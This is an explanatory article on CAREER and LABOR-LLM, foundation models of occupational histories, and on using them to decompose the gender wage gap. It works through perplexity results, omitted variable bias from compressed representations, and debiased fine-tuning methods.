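# Susan Athey, Keyon Vafa and David Blei on foundation models for labor market data

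## Career histories, small surveys and the wage gap question

CAREER is a statistical model that takes the jobs a person has held so far and assigns a probability to every job the person might hold next. Vafa, Palikot and colleagues (2022), in *CAREER*, trained it on about 24 million American resumes and then adjusted it on surveys of roughly 9,000 to 12,000 people each. Women in the United States earn about 80 percent of what men earn per hour, and labor economists have long asked how much of that gap remains between women and men who have had the same career. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), who had all worked on CAREER, estimated the answer with an adapted version of the model in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025.

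Susan Athey is an economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business who works on causal inference and artificial intelligence and won the John Bates Clark Medal in 2007. David Blei is a professor of statistics and computer science at Columbia; Columbia Engineering lists topic models, which find recurring themes in large collections of text, among his main subjects. Keyon Vafa wrote a doctoral thesis at Columbia under Blei, with Athey on the committee, and moved to Harvard in 2023. The project grew out of Athey and Blei's work on shopping. In *SHOPPER*, Ruiz, Athey and Blei (2017) treated a supermarket basket as a sentence and the items in it as words. They estimated a list of numbers for each of nearly six thousand items, using only purchase data. The probability of the next item depended on the customer's tastes and on the average of the lists for the items already in the basket. Taco shells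 in the basket, for example, raise the probability of taco seasoning. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Consumer Preferences for Restaurants and Travel Time*, Athey, Blei and colleagues (2018) similarly modeled lunch choices, using phone location data from the San Francisco Bay Area. Athey studied job changes with Karthik Rajkumar, Lilia Chang and Lisa Simon, and a 2021 model by Rajkumar, Simon and Athey applied SHOPPER's method to occupations, though it used only a worker's most recent job.

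### Too many possible careers, too few people

The CAREER paper represents a career as a sequence of yearly entries, each one of about 330 occupation codes from a scheme by the economists David Autor and David Dorn. Two years of work allow 330 × 330 = 108,900 different histories, three years about 36 million, and ten years about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Most people keep their job from one year to the next, so real careers cover only a tiny fraction of these histories, but those still far outnumber the people in a survey of twelve thousand. The most direct way to relate pay to history would be a regression with a separate term for every possible history. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2023), in *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers*, dismiss this as statistically untenable because the regression would have many more terms than there are people in the data.

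Economists simplified the career histories in their models. They commonly assumed that a person's next job depends only on the current one, an approach that goes back at least to Robert Hall's 1972 work on job turnover. Another approach is to add a few hand-made summaries of the history, such as the time spent in the current job. Many researchers also used fewer occupation categories. Wage studies typically use 20 to 30 broad groups, and some studies of mobility record only whether a person changed jobs.

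These summaries omit details that matter for pay. As Vafa and colleagues recount, Regan and Oaxaca in 2009 and Blau and Kahn in 2013 found that actual years of work explain more of the gender wage gap than "potential experience", a rough measure that ignores time out of work. In 1995, Light and Ureta had used a year-by-year record of experience and found that its timing explains a substantial portion of the gap. None of these studies used the full sequence of occupations.

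### Resumes and surveys

The resumes come from Zippia, a career planning company. The surveys are the usual ones in American labor economics. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) has followed a sample of families since 1968. The National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth (NLSY) follow two cohorts, one aged 14 to 22 in 1979 and the other aged 12 to 17 in 1997. Vafa and colleagues give these figures for the samples they used to build CAREER:

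| | Resumes | NLSY79 | NLSY97 | PSID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.7 million | 12,270 | 8,770 | 12,338 |
| Job-years or survey observations | 245 million | 239,545 | 114,141 | 62,665 |
| Median year | 2007 | 1991 | 2007 | 2011 |
| College graduates | 56% | 23% | 29% | 28% |
| Manual laborers | 7% | 17% | 13% | 12% |
| Unemployment, study, time out of the labor force | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
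| Gender and race | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The resumes also contain no wages, so nobody could estimate a wage gap from them directly. They are noisy because people do not always describe their careers accurately, Zippia inferred each occupation code from the job title and description, and the researchers then translated those codes into the surveys' 330 categories.

Before training CAREER, the researchers dropped the years in which a resume listed no job, so a person who left work for four years and came back appears to have gone straight from one job to the next. Earlier research tied the gender gap partly to such interruptions, and whatever CAREER captures about them must come from the surveys.

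The 56 percent figure for college graduates is probably a share of the resumes with a known degree. It cannot be a share of all resumes, because the same paper's breakdown of education shows no degree for 52.8 percent of them, a bachelor's degree for 23.1 percent and a graduate degree for 4.5 percent. Among resumes with a known degree, that breakdown gives a college graduate share of about 58 percent. If most people who listed no degree had none, the true share of graduates would be close to the surveys' 23 to 29 percent. Even if this guess is wrong, the shortage of manual laborers is enough to show that the resumes are a skewed sample of American workers.

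The surveys are infrequent as well as small. All three moved from yearly interviews to one every two years, the PSID after 1997. The PSID sample above averages only about five observations per person, so a "full history" in that survey can be quite short. For the wage gap work, Vafa and colleagues used a different PSID sample of 91,391 observations from 1990 to 2019. It covers wage and salary workers aged 25 to 64 who had worked at least 26 weeks, outside farming and the military.

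### Borrowing from language models

Developers of large language models faced a similar mismatch between a vast amount of untidy text and small, carefully built datasets. Their solution starts with a transformer, a neural network for sequences. At each point in a sequence, a transformer computes a weighted mix of the items so far. The weights depend on the items themselves, so an early item can get a large weight if it is relevant to what comes next. Engineers designed transformers for words, but the items can also be jobs.

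Researchers first train a foundation model on a very large general dataset, then adapt it to specific tasks. In *AI as a research tool*, Athey reduces the approach to three ideas. The first is that a model can learn from raw sequences without anyone labeling them, by predicting the hidden next item and being corrected when it is wrong. This first round of training is called pretraining. In CAREER's pretraining, the model predicts the next job on a resume.

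Athey's second idea is compression. The model turns a long history into a representation, a fairly short list of numbers. In slides for their 2023 paper, Vafa, Blei and Athey show a career that runs from banker to manager as a list that begins 3.4, −1.1, −3.5, 2.4. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but a useful representation gives similar lists to people with similar careers, so the model can use one person's history to make predictions about another's. The third idea is fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained model further on the smaller dataset of interest instead of starting from random numbers. For the wage gap, the researchers fine-tune on survey data that records both careers and wages. They hope that the features of a career that help to predict the next job also help to predict pay.

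Any model that gives the probability of each possible next job from a worker's history is an occupation model, whether it is a transformer or a table of how often people move between jobs. To compare such models, the CAREER paper uses perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log pₜ )

Here T is the number of years, and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the job the person held in year t. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the jobs a person held in three successive years. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average the model did as well as a uniform guess among four jobs. A uniform guess among all 330 occupations would have a perplexity of 330.

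A model can have a low perplexity and still predict job changes poorly, because staying in the same job is easy to predict. Suppose a worker keeps the same job for nine years and moves in the tenth. A model that gives each stay a probability of 0.9 and the actual move a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of about 1.7 over the ten years, but 100 for the year of the move.

### Splitting the wage gap

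The raw wage gap is the difference between women's average pay and men's. Evelyn Kitagawa (1955), Ronald Oaxaca (1973) and Alan Blinder (1973) published the classic methods for splitting such a difference into an explained gap and an unexplained gap. The explained gap is the part that comes from women and men having different characteristics. The unexplained gap is the average pay difference between women and men with the same characteristics.

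Let H be a career history, W(H) the average log wage of women with that history and M(H) the average log wage of men with it. Write E_f for an average over the histories women have, and E_m for an average over the histories men have. Adding and subtracting E_f[M(H)], the wage men would average if they had women's histories, gives

E_f[W(H)] − E_m[M(H)] = E_f[W(H) − M(H)] + ( E_f[M(H)] − E_m[M(H)] )

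The left side is the raw gap. The first term on the right is the unexplained gap and the second is the explained gap. Log wages turn differences into ratios, so a gap of −0.22 means women earn about 80 percent of men's pay. The formula also requires M(H) for every history that women have, and if no man has had the same history, there are no men to compare those women with.

A small example with invented dollar amounts shows the arithmetic. Everyone in it is now a manager, but each took one of two career paths to get there.

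| Career | Share of women | Share of men | Women's hourly wage | Men's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, then manager | 40% | 80% | $37 | $40 |
| Clerk, then manager | 60% | 20% | $24 | $25 |

Women average $29.20 and men $37.00, so the raw gap is −$7.80 and the wage ratio is 79 percent. Men with the women's mix of careers would average 0.4 × $40 + 0.6 × $25 = $31.00. The explained gap is $31.00 − $37.00 = −$6.00, and the unexplained gap is $29.20 − $31.00 = −$1.80. Adjusting for career history raises the wage ratio to 94 percent.

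Now suppose a survey had recorded only the current job. All these people are managers, so the two groups look identical and the whole $7.80 counts as unexplained. This is omitted variable bias, and a model that compresses careers can reintroduce it by discarding the wrong detail. Adding history can also widen the unexplained gap, as it would have here if the women had been the ones with the better-paid engineering background.

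The split also depends on whose wages are used as the reference. With women's wages, the same table gives an explained gap of −$5.20 and an unexplained gap of −$2.60. Economists call this dependence the index problem. Vafa and colleagues do not try to solve it and follow earlier work in using men's wages.

### The standard specification

The main earlier work is a 2017 review by Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn, whose list of characteristics became the benchmark for the CAREER studies. The list includes years of full-time and part-time experience and their squares, years of schooling, bachelor's and advanced degrees, race and ethnicity, region, union contract coverage, 15 industry categories and 21 occupation categories. A linear regression predicts log wages from these characteristics, usually with separate coefficients for women and men.

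Because the regression is linear, the explained gap is the difference between men's and women's averages for each characteristic, multiplied by the men's coefficient and summed over all the characteristics. If women averaged two fewer years of full-time work, and each year added 0.02 to men's log wages, experience would explain 0.04 of the gap (leaving aside the squared term). But the regression does not distinguish between two managers in the same industry with fifteen years of full-time experience, even if one spent ten of those years as an engineer and the other as a clerk.

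A decomposition only describes the wage gap, whatever characteristics it includes. Vafa and colleagues warn in their slides that decompositions are "descriptive, not causal" and say that their work does not attempt to measure discrimination. The 2023 paper explains why the unexplained gap would be a poor measure of discrimination. The unexplained gap could be zero even if there were discrimination, because past discrimination may have shaped the industries and occupations that women entered. In the invented example, if employers had turned women away from engineering, the method would count the resulting loss of pay within the explained $6.00. A large unexplained gap may also reflect something the survey didn't measure that affects pay and differs between women and men.

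The authors still think the decomposition can guide policy. A large unexplained gap would suggest focusing on bargaining and fairness in how employers set wages, while a large explained gap would suggest focusing on the career paths that lead people to their jobs. But the decomposition doesn't estimate what either kind of policy would achieve.

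## CAREER: predicting a worker's next job

CAREER represents each career history as a list of 192 numbers and predicts the next job from that list. Vafa and colleagues changed the kind of transformer used for text in two ways. They gave the model facts about the worker as well as the sequence of jobs. They also split each prediction into two steps, because workers often keep the same job from one year to the next, while writers seldom use the same word twice in a row.

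### From a history to a prediction

One of the paper's examples is a PSID respondent who became a biological technician (the researchers altered the career slightly to protect the person's privacy). CAREER could predict the move from three earlier entries alone: animal caretaker, engineering technician and student. A simplified career with only those entries, in that order, shows how CAREER calculates its prediction.

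The model holds a list of 192 numbers, known as an embedding, for every occupation. It holds others for each position in a career and for each value of the covariates, which are recorded facts such as the calendar year, the region and the latest degree. To predict the fourth entry, the model adds up the embeddings that apply:

h = e(student) + e(year) + e(region) + e(degree) + e(position)

For the survey data, the model adds gender and race to the same sum. The calendar year also gives the model some information about career breaks, such as when someone's resume entries jump from 2004 to 2009.

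So far the list h describes only the most recent job. The model has a similar list hₛ for each point s in the career, and it uses these lists to decide how much weight each point should get:

weight on s ∝ exp( h · W hₛ )

W is a 192 × 192 grid of numbers that the model learns in training. If W left each list unchanged, entries that resemble the latest one would get the most weight, but training can produce other patterns. Suppose the weights, which add up to 1, are 0.5 for student, 0.3 for engineering technician and 0.2 for animal caretaker. The model multiplies each list by its weight, adds the results to h and passes the sum through a small neural network. That network can respond to combinations, such as technical work together with experience with animals.

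This completes one layer. CAREER has 12 layers, and each one repeats the calculation, with its own parameters, on the lists from the layer before. (Each layer also computes three sets of weights side by side, which lets it track several kinds of relationship at once.) The list that comes out of the last layer is the representation, and the two-step prediction starts from it:

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−η · h))

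P(stay in the current job) = 1 − m

P(move to job j) = m × exp(βⱼ · h) / Σₖ exp(βₖ · h)

Here m is the probability of a move, and the sum runs over every job k except the current one. The model learns η, a list of 192 numbers, and a separate list βⱼ for each job. If m were 0.4 for the student, and a move had a 5 percent chance of being to biological technician, the model would give that job a probability of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

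For the real career, CAREER ranked biological technician as the most likely move. A regression ranked it 40th, and a simpler model that averages past jobs ranked it 37th. Each rank is one place lower in a talk by Vafa, Palikot and colleagues, *Learning a Low-Dimensional Representation of Job History for Economic Prediction*, probably because the talk included staying in the same job as an option. The researchers selected this single example, so it is weak evidence of how often CAREER does so well.

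### Training and tests

CAREER has 5.6 million parameters, which training adjusts together to raise the probability the model assigns to the jobs people actually held. Pretraining on the resumes took 18 hours on one GPU, and fine-tuning took 7 to 23 minutes per survey. The parameters for unemployment, study, time out of the labor force, gender and race start fine-tuning at random values because the resumes lack the data needed to learn them.

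The researchers trained the models on 70 percent of each survey, used 10 percent to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining 20 percent. They compared CAREER with three other models. The Markov regression uses the last two jobs, the covariates and a few summaries such as years in the current job. Bag-of-jobs, which is based on SHOPPER, averages the embeddings of all jobs before the latest one. NEMO is a neural network from 2017 designed for large resume datasets. These three models learned only from the surveys. In the table of perplexities, where lower is better, "two-stage" means a model first predicts whether the worker changes jobs.

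| Model | PSID | NLSY79 | NLSY97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov regression | 18.97 | 15.03 | 20.81 |
| Bag-of-jobs | 16.21 | 13.09 | 16.20 |
| NEMO | 17.58 | 12.82 | 18.38 |
| Markov regression, two-stage | 15.60 | 13.30 | 15.47 |
| Bag-of-jobs, two-stage | 15.40 | 12.68 | 15.11 |
| NEMO, two-stage | 15.23 | 12.37 | 15.13 |
| CAREER, one stage, no resumes | 15.26 | 12.20 | 16.19 |
| CAREER, two-stage, no resumes | 14.79 | 12.00 | 15.22 |
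| CAREER, two-stage, with resumes | 13.88 | 11.32 | 14.15 |

These figures come from the 2022 version of the paper. Vafa and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

The full CAREER model has the best score on every survey, but much of its lead over the standard Markov regression comes from two-stage prediction, which any model can use. On the PSID, CAREER beats the regression by 5.09 points. Adding two-stage prediction to the regression cuts that lead by 3.37 points, or about two thirds. On NLSY97, the same change cuts the lead by about 80 percent.

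The rest of CAREER's advantage comes partly from the transformer and partly from pretraining on resumes. Without pretraining, the two-stage CAREER still has lower perplexity than the best two-stage rival, by 0.44 on the PSID and 0.37 on NLSY79. On NLSY97 its perplexity is 15.22, slightly worse than bag-of-jobs at 15.11, so CAREER's advantage there depends entirely on pretraining. The researchers chose the size of the version without pretraining based on its NLSY79 results, and a different size might have done a little better on NLSY97. Pretraining lowers perplexity by 0.91 on the PSID, 0.68 on NLSY79 and 1.07 on NLSY97.

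Only CAREER was trained on the resumes, so the table doesn't show whether a simpler model would have gained as much from them. In a separate test that partly addresses this question, the researchers trained several models on the resumes and tested them on other resumes. CAREER scored 5.05, bag-of-jobs 5.26 and the regression 5.34. These overall differences are small because most entries repeat the previous year's job. The differences were larger when a worker returned to a job held earlier in the career, with CAREER scoring 34, bag-of-jobs 57 and the regression 130. For jobs that were new to the worker, the scores were 359, 411 and 415. These scores also reflect the probability the model gave to the worker changing jobs at all, so a score above 330 doesn't mean that a model was worse than guessing among the 330 occupations.

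The amount of resume data also matters. When Vafa and colleagues pretrained CAREER on random subsets of the resumes and tested it on NLSY79, subsets of fewer than 20,000 brought no improvement. Above that, perplexity fell along a power law, from about 12.0 at 20,000 resumes to 11.3 at 23.7 million, or roughly 2 percent for every tenfold increase in data.

### Forecasts and wages

The researchers also tested forecasts several years ahead. They trained every model on data up to 2014, used two-stage prediction, and sampled 1,000 possible future careers per person to estimate the probability of each job in 2015, 2017 and 2019. For the longest forecasts on NLSY97, which the researchers count as six years ahead, CAREER's perplexity was 30.19, 17 percent lower than the best other model's 36.29. On the PSID, it was 15 percent lower. CAREER's lead was smaller over two years, at 10 percent on NLSY97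 and 7 percent on the PSID. All the models received updated information on education during the forecast period, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

The test closest to the wage gap question used the representation in a wage regression. The researchers took Blau and Kahn's specification, with small changes, and added CAREER's numbers as extra terms:

log wage = α + θ · x + γ · h

Here x holds Blau and Kahn's characteristics and h is the representation of the worker's job history. The researchers used a smaller version of CAREER, with four layers and 64 numbers per career. They fine-tuned it only to predict jobs, then kept h fixed and estimated the regression coefficients α, θ and γ. On workers left out of the estimation, adding h reduced the average squared error in all six years tested between 1981 and 2011. In 2009 the error fell from 0.204 to 0.183, or about 10 percent. Job histories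 therefore contain information about pay that the usual summaries miss, and CAREER captured some of it although its training included no wage data.

### Bias from the resumes

Athey, Vafa and Blei warn that the biases of the resume data may survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on surveys is meant to correct the model for the American population while keeping what it learned from resumes, but it cannot separate useful patterns from skewed ones. The final representation depends on where fine-tuning starts. If the model learned mainly how graduates move between jobs from the resumes, a few thousand survey respondents may not be enough to correct how it represents manual workers' careers.

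A better average score on a representative survey doesn't rule this out, because a model can improve for most people and get worse for a small group. The authors add that even with representative data, predictions may be more accurate for majority groups because those groups are larger. They advise researchers to audit the resumes, reweight them where necessary and check accuracy within demographic groups before using the model for economic analysis.

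### LABOR-LLM

CAREER's pretraining needs a proprietary resume dataset. In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) replaced the resumes with an ordinary language model. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, whose weights Meta has released for download. The smaller version has about 1,250 times as many parameters as CAREER. The figures here are from the 2024 version of the paper, which the authors revised in January 2026.

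The method turns each survey respondent's history into a text that resembles a resume, with the person's education and job title for each surveyed year. Llama-2 predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a job title takes between 2 and 28 of them. To get the probability of a job in 1989, say, the researchers cut the text off just before that year's job title and multiply the probabilities of the title's tokens:

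P(title) = P(first token | history) × P(second token | history, first token) × …

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on these texts. They also repeated CAREER's pretraining and fine-tuning to test both methods on the same people, and left out birth year because CAREER doesn't use it.

| Model | PSID | NLSY79 | NLSY97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of moves between jobs | 14.65 | 14.26 | 10.05 |
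| Llama-2-7B, unadapted | 361.74 | 292.35 | 219.56 |
| Llama-2-13B, unadapted | 149.86 | 133.32 | 113.77 |
| CAREER | 8.62 | 8.61 | 6.40 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 8.36 | 8.39 | 6.40 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 8.31 | 8.35 | 6.34 |

On the PSID, the unadapted 7B model does worse than a uniform guess among the 335 occupations, because it gives much of its probability to plausible job titles that aren't on the list. Adding the full list of titles and ten example careers to the prompt helps a great deal. With that prompt, the newer Llama-3.1-8B reached a perplexity of 16.4 on a tenth of the PSID test sample, which is still no better than a simple table of how often people move from one job to another. The models that Athey and colleagues tested without fine-tuning were all small, and language models have improved greatly since, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current model would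 do.

The fine-tuned language models have lower perplexity than CAREER on the PSID and NLSY79, though the 7B model's is only about 3 percent lower. On NLSY97, the 7B model ties with CAREER and the 13B model does slightly better. The fine-tuned 7B model also estimates the probability that a worker will stay or move more accurately than CAREER does, which surprised the authors because CAREER has a separate step for predicting this.

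The 13B Llama model may not be better than the 7B one. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning 12 times on resampled PSID data, and the 13B model's average lead was 0.034, with a standard error of 0.029. Adding survey data was at least as useful as using the larger model. The 7B model fine-tuned on all three surveys together beat the 13B model fine-tuned on only one, although the difference on the PSID could again be due to chance.

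The fine-tuning data must still come from people similar to those whose jobs the model predicts. A 7B model fine-tuned on the PSID had a perplexity of 10.5 on NLSY97, against 6.35 for one fine-tuned on NLSY97 itself. Knowing a person's gender also helped, since perplexity rose from 8.18 to 9.22 when the researchers assigned gender at random in the PSID test data. Longer job histories improved predictions too, with diminishing returns. For people with 15 to 19 earlier PSID observations, using the last ten instead of the last five lowered perplexity by 0.19, and using 15 lowered it by only another 0.04.

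### Why the two papers' scores differ

CAREER scores 13.88 on the PSID in its own paper and 8.62 in the LABOR-LLM paper. The difference comes from the samples, so scores can't be compared across the two papers. The LABOR-LLM paper's PSID sample starts in 1981 and has 31,056 people and 313,622 observations, about five times as many observations as in the CAREER paper. This gives the model more careers to learn from and about twice as much history per person.

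The two NLSY97 samples are closer in size, yet CAREER's score falls from 14.15 to 6.40. This may be partly because people in education account for 34 percent of the observations in the newer sample, and a student's next state is often easy to predict. The CAREER paper, by contrast, included only people over 18.

### Job titles and mislabeled jobs

To test whether the meaning of job titles helps Llama-2, Athey and colleagues replaced each title with an arbitrary code ("Cashiers" became "job_045") and fine-tuned the 7B model again. Its perplexity on the PSID rose from 8.18 to 8.83, worse than CAREER's 8.62, even though Llama-2 was given birth years in this test and CAREER was not. Llama-2's advantage therefore seems to depend on prior knowledge associated with occupations' names.

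Some of those job names look wrong. In the PSID sample, 5.8 percent of observations are labeled "Postmasters and mail superintendents", which makes it the most common paid job. But the whole country had between 24,000 and 43,000 full-time postmasters each year from 2000 to 2006, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series. Repairers of coin and vending machines make up 2.5 percent of the sample, and phlebotomists, who draw blood, make up 2.1 percent.

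The likely cause is the conversion from occupation codes to titles. The survey codes have no titles, so the researchers matched them to another classification and used its titles. A broad code can cover many occupations, and the conversion may have given them all the title of one narrow occupation. For instance, an occupation list on the World Bank's data site has a single code for "miscellaneous managers" that includes postmasters. *Women in the Labor Force* (2009) lists 36,000 postmasters and 2.36 million "managers, all other", so most of the PSID's postmasters are probably other kinds of managers.

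The comparison with CAREER is still valid despite the wrong titles, because both models predict the same categories whatever they are called. But the wrong titles give Llama-2 misleading information about what people do, which fine-tuning has to overcome, so correct titles might improve its scores. The wrong titles would also mislead anyone who read an individual prediction literally.

### Doing without private data

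LABOR-LLM lets other economists do this work with public surveys and a downloadable model. The main expense is computing, which becomes a serious obstacle when researchers need to fine-tune many times to measure statistical uncertainty. Researchers can also use public resume data. *STEP* (2026) predicts the next job with a smaller, purpose-built neural network and JobHop, a public dataset that its authors had created by using language models to extract careers from resumes. The model takes the exact time between jobs as an input and gives earlier jobs less influence as that time grows.

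## Why good predictions can give a wrong wage gap

The version of CAREER used for wages compresses a career of any length into 64 numbers, so it has to discard information. Vafa and colleagues show that if the discarded information is related to both pay and gender, the estimate of the unexplained wage gap has omitted variable bias. Fine-tuning the model to predict wages makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

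In another invented group of managers, former engineers earn $50 an hour and former clerks earn $30. Eighty percent of the men and 20 percent of the women are former engineers, and the rest are former clerks. Women and men with the same history earn the same, so the true unexplained gap is zero. Men average 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $30 = $46, and women average $34. If the representation keeps only the current job, it is the same for everyone, so the whole difference of −$12 counts as unexplained.

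A model trained on wages would probably preserve a distinction worth $20 an hour, but it could more easily lose a smaller one. Suppose former engineers earned $41 and former clerks $39. Dropping the distinction would add only 0.64 to the average squared error of the wage predictions, compared with 64 in the original example. Both figures assume that the model knows each worker's gender, as the paper's wage models do. The extra error is a hundred times smaller, but the false wage gap is only ten times smaller, at −$1.20, or about 3 percent of pay. If other influences gave wages a standard deviation of $15, the extra error would be about 0.3 percent of the variance in wages, which a researcher comparing prediction scores could easily miss.

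### The size of the bias

As before, H is a career history and M(H) is the average pay of men with that history, here in dollars instead of logs. Write R for the representation of H, and M(R) for the average pay of men with that representation. The propensity e(H) is the probability that a worker with history H is a woman, and o(H) = e(H) / (1 − e(H)) is the same thing expressed as odds. The bias is

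bias = (men / women) × E_m[ (M(R) − M(H)) × (o(R) − o(H)) ]

where E_m is again an average over men and the first factor is the ratio of men to women in the population. The first difference inside the average is the information about pay that the representation loses, and the second is the information about gender. With equal numbers of men and women, the managers give these values:

| Men's history | Share of men | M(R) − M(H) | o(R) − o(H) | Share × product |
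|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, then manager | 80% | 46 − 50 = −4 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | −2.40 |
| Clerk, then manager | 20% | 46 − 30 = 16 | 1 − 4 = −3 | −9.60 |

The last column adds up to −$12, as it should. The equation here follows the derivation in the appendix of the 2025 preprint. The equation in the preprint's main text has an extra minus sign and would give +$12.

The bias is zero if the representation keeps everything in the history that predicts men's pay, or everything that predicts gender. It is also zero if the lost information about pay is unrelated to the lost information about gender. For example, losing a detail that affects pay causes no bias if the detail is equally common among women and men with the same representation. An earlier workshop paper, *Adjusting the Gender Wage Gap with a Low-Dimensional Representation of Job History*, used a stricter condition, that each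 representation correspond to the same full job history for women and men.

The odds in the formula can be very large. If 99 percent of the workers with a particular history are women, the odds are 99, and a small error in the predicted pay of the few men with that history can greatly distort the gap. Vafa and colleagues therefore warn that a model fine-tuned only on wages can have an arbitrarily large bias unless it recovers the exact relationship between history and pay.

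### What the theorem requires

The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which an estimate based on a representation approaches the true gap, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Here n is the number of observations in the survey, so four times as much data halves the error. The theorem covers an estimator called augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), which combines a wage model with a propensity model:

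estimate = (1/N) × [ Σ over women (wage − M̂(R)) − Σ over men ô(R) × (wage − M̂(R)) ]

N is the number of women, and the hats mark estimates. The first sum compares each woman's wage with the predicted wage of men with the same representation. The second sum corrects the wage model using its errors on men, with more weight on men whose careers resemble women's.

Suppose the wage model predicts $46 for every man in the example. The first sum gives −$12 per woman. If the propensity model uses the full history, the correction is −(0.8 × 0.25 × $4 − 0.2 × 4 × $16) = +$12, and the estimate is zero, which is correct. But if the propensity model also uses only the fact that everyone is a manager, the odds are 1 for every man, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at −$12. AIPW can correct for a poor wage model, but not if both models leave out the same distinction.

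The theorem's first condition is therefore that the omitted variable bias shrinks faster than 1/√n. Otherwise the bias could remain as large as the sampling error, and confidence intervals would be centered on the wrong value.

The wage and propensity models must also be accurate given the representation. Neither needs to be very accurate alone, because the requirement is that the product of their errors shrink faster than 1/√n. For example, if each error shrinks like n^(−0.3), the product shrinks like n^(−0.6), which is fast enough.

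Overlap must also hold, which means that propensities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. For the wage gap estimates, the researchers drop workers whose estimated propensity is below 0.01 or above 0.99. The remaining, more technical conditions are that the representation must converge as the data grows, the wage errors must stay within a limit, and researchers must train the models on different people from those they use to calculate the gap.

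Standard double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, requires wage and propensity models that are accurate for the full history. Vafa, Athey and Blei only require the models to be accurate for the representation, which is much easier with 64 numbers than with a decade of jobs, but they add the condition on omitted variable bias. If the representation were the full history, that bias would be zero and the theorem would reduce to the standard result.

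This trade makes the problem easier only if the representation is good. Setting aside the ratio of men to women, the bias can be as large as the typical loss of pay information multiplied by the typical loss of gender information. The errors that come from the wage and propensity models in double machine learning may reappear as compression errors. Any gain has to come from pretraining, which uses 24 million resumes to learn a representation that couldn't be learned from a small survey alone. Vafa and colleagues support this argument by citing the success of pretraining in computer vision, language and protein research. That success was mostly in prediction, so it's only indirect evidence that pretraining keeps the information a wage gap estimate needs.

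Researchers also cannot check the first condition directly, because calculating the bias requires M(H), men's average pay for each full history. They use the representation because nobody can estimate that function well. The authors don't prove that their fine-tuning methods make the bias shrink fast enough, so the condition remains an assumption.

### Three ways to fine-tune

The paper's three methods of debiased fine-tuning all start from the pretrained CAREER model and update all its parameters. The wage models combine a small neural network, which takes the representation as input, with a linear regression on Blau and Kahn's characteristics. The researchers pretrained 16 copies of CAREER, fine-tuned each one and combined the results.

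**Multi-task fine-tuning** trains one representation to predict both wages and gender. It minimizes

Σ [ (wage − predicted wage)² − η × log(probability given to the worker's actual gender) ]

where η sets the relative importance of the two tasks. The researchers used η = 1, following earlier work by Shi, Blei and Veitch. In the example, knowing whether a manager used to be an engineer or a clerk raises the share of correct guesses about gender from 50 to 80 percent. The second term therefore encourages the model to keep the distinction even if it matters little for predicting pay.

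**Projection fine-tuning** alternates between the two tasks, training the model on wages until its predictions stop improving on held-out data, then on gender, then on wages again. This removes the need to choose η, though it may take longer. The researchers stopped after the second round of wage training because the results got worse after that.

**Difference-based fine-tuning** estimates the gap between women's and men's pay directly. The relationship between history and pay may be complicated for each group while the difference between the groups is fairly simple. The researchers first train a model of m(H), the average wage of all workers with history H, and a model of the propensity e(H), each with its own representation. They then hold both models fixed and train a third representation to minimize

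Σ [ (wage − m(H)) − (A − e(H)) × τ(R) ]²

Here A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and τ(R) is the estimated gap. If the true gap for a history is τ, women with that history earn (1 − e)τ more than m on average, and men earn eτ less. For the former engineers, m is $50 and e is 0.2. An estimated gap of zero fits perfectly because everyone earns $50. An estimated gap of −$12 would wrongly put women's wages $9.60 below $50 and men's $2.40 above it.

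The accuracy of the result depends on the models of m and e. If both keep only the current job, m is $40 and e is 0.5 for everyone, and the gap that minimizes the expression is −$12, so the method would reproduce the bias it is meant to remove.

### Choosing between the methods

The true gap is unknown in real data, so Vafa and colleagues recommend choosing the method with the lowest score on the R-learner metric. A method's score is the average value of the expression above for people left out of training, with the method's estimate of the gap in place of τ. The metric is named after the R-learner, Nie and Wager's method for estimating how the effect of a treatment varies between people.

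The metric has the same weakness as difference-based fine-tuning. It takes its values for m and e from versions of CAREER fine-tuned in the standard way, and if both models lose a distinction, the metric can favor an estimate that has lost it too. The authors acknowledge that the metric is sensitive to these models. The metric may also favor difference-based fine-tuning, which minimizes the same expression during training. If the models of m and e are wrong, the method can learn errors that improve its score on the metric.

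### Tests with a known wage gap

To test the methods, the researchers ran semi-synthetic experiments that combined real career histories from the PSID with simulated genders and wages. They trained a transformer much larger than CAREER and treated its representation as the truth. (It was 20 times larger according to the paper's text and 10 times according to the appendix.) They used half of its features to determine gender and half to determine wages, and varied whether the two sets shared none, half or all of their features. They also varied the size of the true gap and the amount of random variation in wages, using three values of each.

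This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings with ten datasets each, or 270 datasets in all. The text of the 2025 preprint mentions 400 simulations, but this number seems to be left over from the 2024 version.

Each row of the table averages the appendix's results over nine settings. Zero means the same error as standard fine-tuning on wages alone, and a positive number means a smaller error. The last column is the correlation between the R-learner metric and the actual error, so a higher number means the metric tracks the actual error more closely.

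| Features shared by wages and gender | Ordinary regression | Multi-task | Projection | Difference-based | Metric's correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Half | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| All | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

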